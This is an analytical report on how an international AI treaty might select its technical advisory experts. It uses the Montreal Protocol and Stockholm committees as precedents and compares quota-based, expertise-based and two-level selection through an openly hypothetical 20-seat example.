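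The methyl bromide committee has a mixed record of getting its advice adopted. It assessed governments' requests to keep using the fumigant after the general phase-out, and the last request came in 2025. According to TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a presentation to the parties in July, the phase-out had eliminated 62,000 tonnes of use over 30 years. But the treaty exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipment. The committee reports that virtually all pre-shipment uses, about 3,000 tonnes a year, have effective alternatives but continue. The same committee advised on both the phased-out and exempt uses, so the treaty's controls probably explain the difference, rather than the committee's membership.

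### Publishing a list of missing skills

The Montreal panel must also publish what expertise it has and needs, and update this at least once a year. Many entries in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026) combine a skill with a place, so regional knowledge is part of the technical qualification for those seats. The fire suppression committee wants someone who knows about recovering halons, an older type of firefighting gas, from ships broken up in Pakistan. The foams committee needs experts from small and medium-sized firms in southern Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, and the medical committee needs people who know inhaler manufacturing in Africa, China and South America.

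Governments don't always use the list. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/8* urged them to consult it before nominating experts, repeating a request from the previous year's meeting. It also asked them to use a standard nomination form, which the secretariat would post for other governments to see. Even so, some gaps persist. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2025) included the fire suppression committee's need for knowledge of hydrofluorocarbons and their alternatives in Central or South America, and that need was still listed a year later.

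The people who write the list can also overlook gaps in their own membership. The 2026 list has no vacancies for senior experts, even though the main panel has no one from sub-Saharan Africa. Senior experts are panel members whom the parties appoint for expertise that the co-chairs lack, and the terms of all six end in 2026. The refrigeration committee also lists no needs, although the terms of 39 of its 42 members end that year. Reappointing both groups would keep their expertise but leave little room for new people. Letting governments propose entries for the list would make such gaps easier to notice.

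### Inviting experts who are not members

The Stockholm review committee can invite experts who aren't members. In a decision published by InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties, the committee chose two criteria for selecting them: the need for a particular field of expertise or knowledge of a specific substance, and an appropriate balance between developed and developing countries. It sent both criteria to the Conference of the Parties for possible adoption.

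Inviting specialists suits a committee whose agenda changes from one chemical to the next. It might need a specialist in brominated dioxins for two years and then a pesticide economist. The criteria don't cover voting, but if only the 31 members vote, the committee can invite any number of specialists without changing how votes are divided among regions.

The Montreal committees have a similar category of "consulting experts", who serve renewable one-year terms. Of the six serving in May 2026, four were from the United States, one from Britain and one from Australia. Their employers included the US Army and an American shipbuilder. Inviting experts can bring back an imbalance that the regular seats were meant to correct, which is a good reason to apply the Stockholm committee's second criterion.

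An invited specialist can influence a committee's decisions without having a vote. If only the specialist understands a method, the members may adopt that person's view. A committee could reduce this risk by inviting two specialists who have different employers and are likely to disagree.

### Evidence from AI companies

Companies can contribute what they know without having employees on the committee. The Montreal panel admits no observers, but anyone can submit information with prior notice, and the panel can hear them in person if it considers this necessary. Under a similar rule, an AI company's engineers could present test results or explain how much computing power a new method saves, then leave before the members discuss what to advise.

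Companies would still choose what to reveal. A committee could limit this by sending the same written questions to every major developer and publishing the names of those that answered. Comparing a company's answers with its rivals' might show that they were misleading. If a company refused to answer, the committee would need help from the government with authority over it, so the treaty should oblige governments to provide that help.

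The Montreal committees also give seats to company staff. Most of the 19 members of the foams committee work for companies. Kingspan employs two of them, from Britain and Turkey, and Huntsman another two, from Belgium and Singapore, so spreading seats across countries did not stop two companies from holding four of them. Company staff know how factories make foam, which few outsiders do. Giving them seats would be riskier for frontier AI because so few companies develop it, and two or three of them could supply most of the committee's knowledge of training. Whichever approach a treaty takes, people who hold seats or give evidence should have to disclose their interests.

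### Paid time, training and access to models

TEAP reports that its experts are unpaid and that members of the main panel can spend up to half their working time on it. Many experts from developed countries also lack money for travel, because some governments nominate people without paying their costs and some companies have stopped giving staff travel money or time off. The panel wants travel funding for members from any country. A fund only for poorer countries would exclude a self-employed specialist in Canada, although an expert in Malawi is likely to have fewer other ways to fund travel.

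Paying members for their time need not cost much. Paying ten members from poorer countries $40,000 a year each for half their time would cost an AI treaty $400,000 a year. UNFCCC's *Terms of reference of the Article 6.4 mechanism expert panels*, drafted for the Paris Agreement's carbon market, offers a precedent in its section on remuneration. But a member who depends on that income may hesitate to annoy whoever decides on reappointment.

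Experts can begin training before they are appointed. The Montreal panel sets up temporary task forces to answer particular questions from governments. New experts can learn how the panel works by serving on them, while existing members judge whether the newcomers are suitable. For governments that need help at home, Hassanali and colleagues point to the high seas treaty, which requires its scientific body to create a roster of experts who can help countries with little capacity to carry out and evaluate environmental assessments.

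For an AI committee, members would also need access to models and enough computing power to test them. If the treaty's secretariat negotiated this for all members together, a member in Accra could run the same tests as one at Stanford. Companies might still restrict what members published, or withdraw access after an unwelcome result. Training could teach a university lecturer to spot a weak safety test, but it will not make them a frontier engineer within a four-year term.

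### What AI proposals say about choosing experts

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The proposed limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so the choice of technical advisers could matter a great deal. Any limit also needs regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit, while other researchers suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

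Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The choice of experts would then depend largely on which countries had an institute. Their review lists institutes in Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and one run by the EU. Countries in Africa and Latin America would have to set up their own institutes or get a say in some other way.

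Bommasani (2025) makes a very different suggestion in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposing that the AI research conference help scientists reach agreement on policy. Bommasani considers a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. More than 16,000 people attended the 2024 conference in person, and online participation could help those who can't get visas. Companies have a large presence at NeurIPS and help fund it, but Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest when reviewing papers.

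The conference would offer a wide choice of specialists, but open participation doesn't guarantee regional balance. Only two of the lead authors in 2025 worked in Africa. Bommasani also attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' deep involvement in selecting its experts, which a conference of researchers would lack. The Group of 77's plan for the UN panel had the opposite priorities, with governments electing a regionally balanced bureau.

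### Filling 20 seats in three ways

Suppose all 193 UN members join an AI treaty with a technical annex. The annex requires oversight of any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, specifies safety tests and sets rules for inspecting data centres. A 20-seat committee advises on changes to the annex.

Under a strict quota, each of the five regional groups independently fills four seats based on candidates' general reputation in AI. The groups tend to choose university researchers who can evaluate models, along with officials and academics who know how people use AI locally.

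If selection depended on expertise alone, a central office would rank all candidates by their record in frontier research. If the seats followed the regional shares of NeurIPS lead authors, 11 would go to the Western group and nine to Asia-Pacific. About seven members would work in China and six in the United States.

The two-level arrangement draws on the Montreal Protocol. Four specialist groups, each with 15 people, cover training and testing, chips and data centres, security, and economic and local effects. Each group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and all eight co-chairs sit on the main committee. The regional groups fill the other 12 seats so that each region has four in total. They work from a published list of missing skills and must propose two qualified people per seat.

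The table gives an invented but plausible result for each method.

| Skill | Seats needed | Strict quota | Expertise alone | Two-level main committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Testing models | 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Chips and data centres | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Economic costs of restrictions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Local languages and public services | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

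Each committee has different gaps.

| Method | Skills missing or scarce | Regions missing | Likely objectors with no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict quota | Training, chips and data centres | None | The United States, China or India, if their groups choose others |
| Expertise alone | Economic costs, local languages and public services | Africa, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean | India, Brazil and most African governments |
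| Two-level | Training, except in the specialist group | None on the main committee, but several among the training specialists | Governments with nobody in the group whose findings affect them most |

If states took strict turns under the quota, the United States would hold a seat about once every seven terms, and China and India about once every 13 or 14. Selecting on expertise alone would leave 110 of the 193 states in regions with no member. If the parties decided by consensus, any one of those 110 states could block the committee's advice.

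Suppose developers learn to train the same models with a tenth of the computation, so that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model that used to take 10²⁶. The committee then has to decide whether to recommend a lower limit. Only one member of the quota committee can check the developers' figures, so the others must rely on that person. The committee chosen for expertise can recalculate the limit quickly, but none of its members has studied how a lower limit would affect a public hospital in Brazil that relies on newer models.

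In a two-level system, one specialist group works out the new limit and another estimates the costs. If the treaty copies the Montreal rule, the main committee must forward both reports unchanged. The two-level process takes longer, which would be a serious drawback if the limit needed revision every couple of months. The parties could authorise the committee to lower the limit by up to a factor of ten between conferences, but governments whose companies would bear the cost may well refuse.

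The two-level arrangement's advantage comes partly from its size of 72 people, since a strict quota for 72 seats would also bring in more training specialists. However, the two-level version needs only 20 people to agree on the final advice and doesn't require every region to supply frontier engineers. Most of those engineers would still come from a few countries, so other governments would depend heavily on the training group's developing-country co-chair to question the group's calculations. An African government might not find this very reassuring if that co-chair were Chinese.
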